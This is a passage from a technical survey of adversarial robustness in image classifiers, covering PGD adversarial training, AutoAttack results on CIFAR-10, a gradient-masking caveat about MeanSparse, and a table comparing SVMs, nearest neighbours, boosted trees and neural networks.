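In practice, PGD approximates the maximum. For each batch of training images, the computer runs about ten PGD steps against the current network, then updates the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that this makes each training step take nine times as much computation.

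Researchers usually test trained classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* reports that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44% for the original method to 71% about six years later. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% by training on 300 million generated images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then raised the best result from 73.71% to 75.28% by altering an already trained network.

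That last gain may be overstated. The alteration replaces a feature's value with its average whenever the two are close, which also removes the gradient there, and missing gradients have made weak defences look strong before. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists 75.28% as the highest accuracy under attack among 98 CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, the newest of which date from 2024. The network that reached it is 93.6% accurate on unaltered pictures, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. The transformer that Wu and colleagues trained reaches 74.97% under attack and is more accurate than that network on unaltered pictures.

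Much of the progress comes from larger networks and extra data. *Robust Alignment* (2026) gives results for a small network, on which earlier methods of adversarial training reach only about 50%. In a test by Wu and colleagues, a transformer kept 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack when trained only on the real CIFAR-10 pictures, and 73.8% when nine-tenths of its training pictures were generated. The boosted trees were trained without generated pictures, so it is fairer to compare their 25.3% with the transformer's 56.9%.

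The trees' 25.3% is a guaranteed minimum, whereas a stronger attack could lower the transformer's figure. In Andriushchenko and Hein's comparison, the best network with a guarantee was guaranteed only 32.0%. Most of the networks' lead over trees therefore holds only if the attacks used to test the networks came close to the worst case. Years of testing make that likely for the leading networks, but nobody has proved it.

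Perfect accuracy under attack is not a sensible target either. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their scaling curves that networks' accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. In a small test, people also scored about 90% on pictures altered to fool the best network, because about a tenth of them no longer matched their original labels.

### The families compared

On photographs, neural networks trained against attacks resist best. They beat boosted trees, the only classical family with figures that can be compared, by a wide margin. On digits, no family leads in every norm. The table leaves out the HOG classifiers from Hsain and colleagues, who tested them only with attacks made on a neural network.

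| Family | Strongest attack | Representative result | Gain from training | How far the figures compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVMs | Exact for linear; gradient-based for RBF | 8s and 9s, ℓ2 budget of 2: 79% error for linear, 66% for RBF | Stronger regularisation cut the linear SVM's error from 100% to 79% | With each other, but not with the ℓ∞ results below |
| Nearest neighbours | Exact for k = 1; gradients of distances for larger k | MNIST medians: 1.5 in ℓ2, 0.19 in ℓ∞ | Removing 14% of stored images raised the change needed by 39% for 1s and 7s | With the networks that Schott and colleagues tested, though the attacks were not exact; the pruning test used compressed images |
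| Boosted trees | Exact | At most 12.5% error on MNIST at 0.3; 74.7% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Error on 2s and 6s fell from 89.6% to 3.8% | With networks at the same budgets, but the trees' figures are guarantees |
| Neural networks | AutoAttack, approximate | 24.7% error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Error on MNIST at 0.3 fell from 100% to 12% | With trees at the same budgets, but the networks had far more training data on CIFAR-10 and their true error may be higher |
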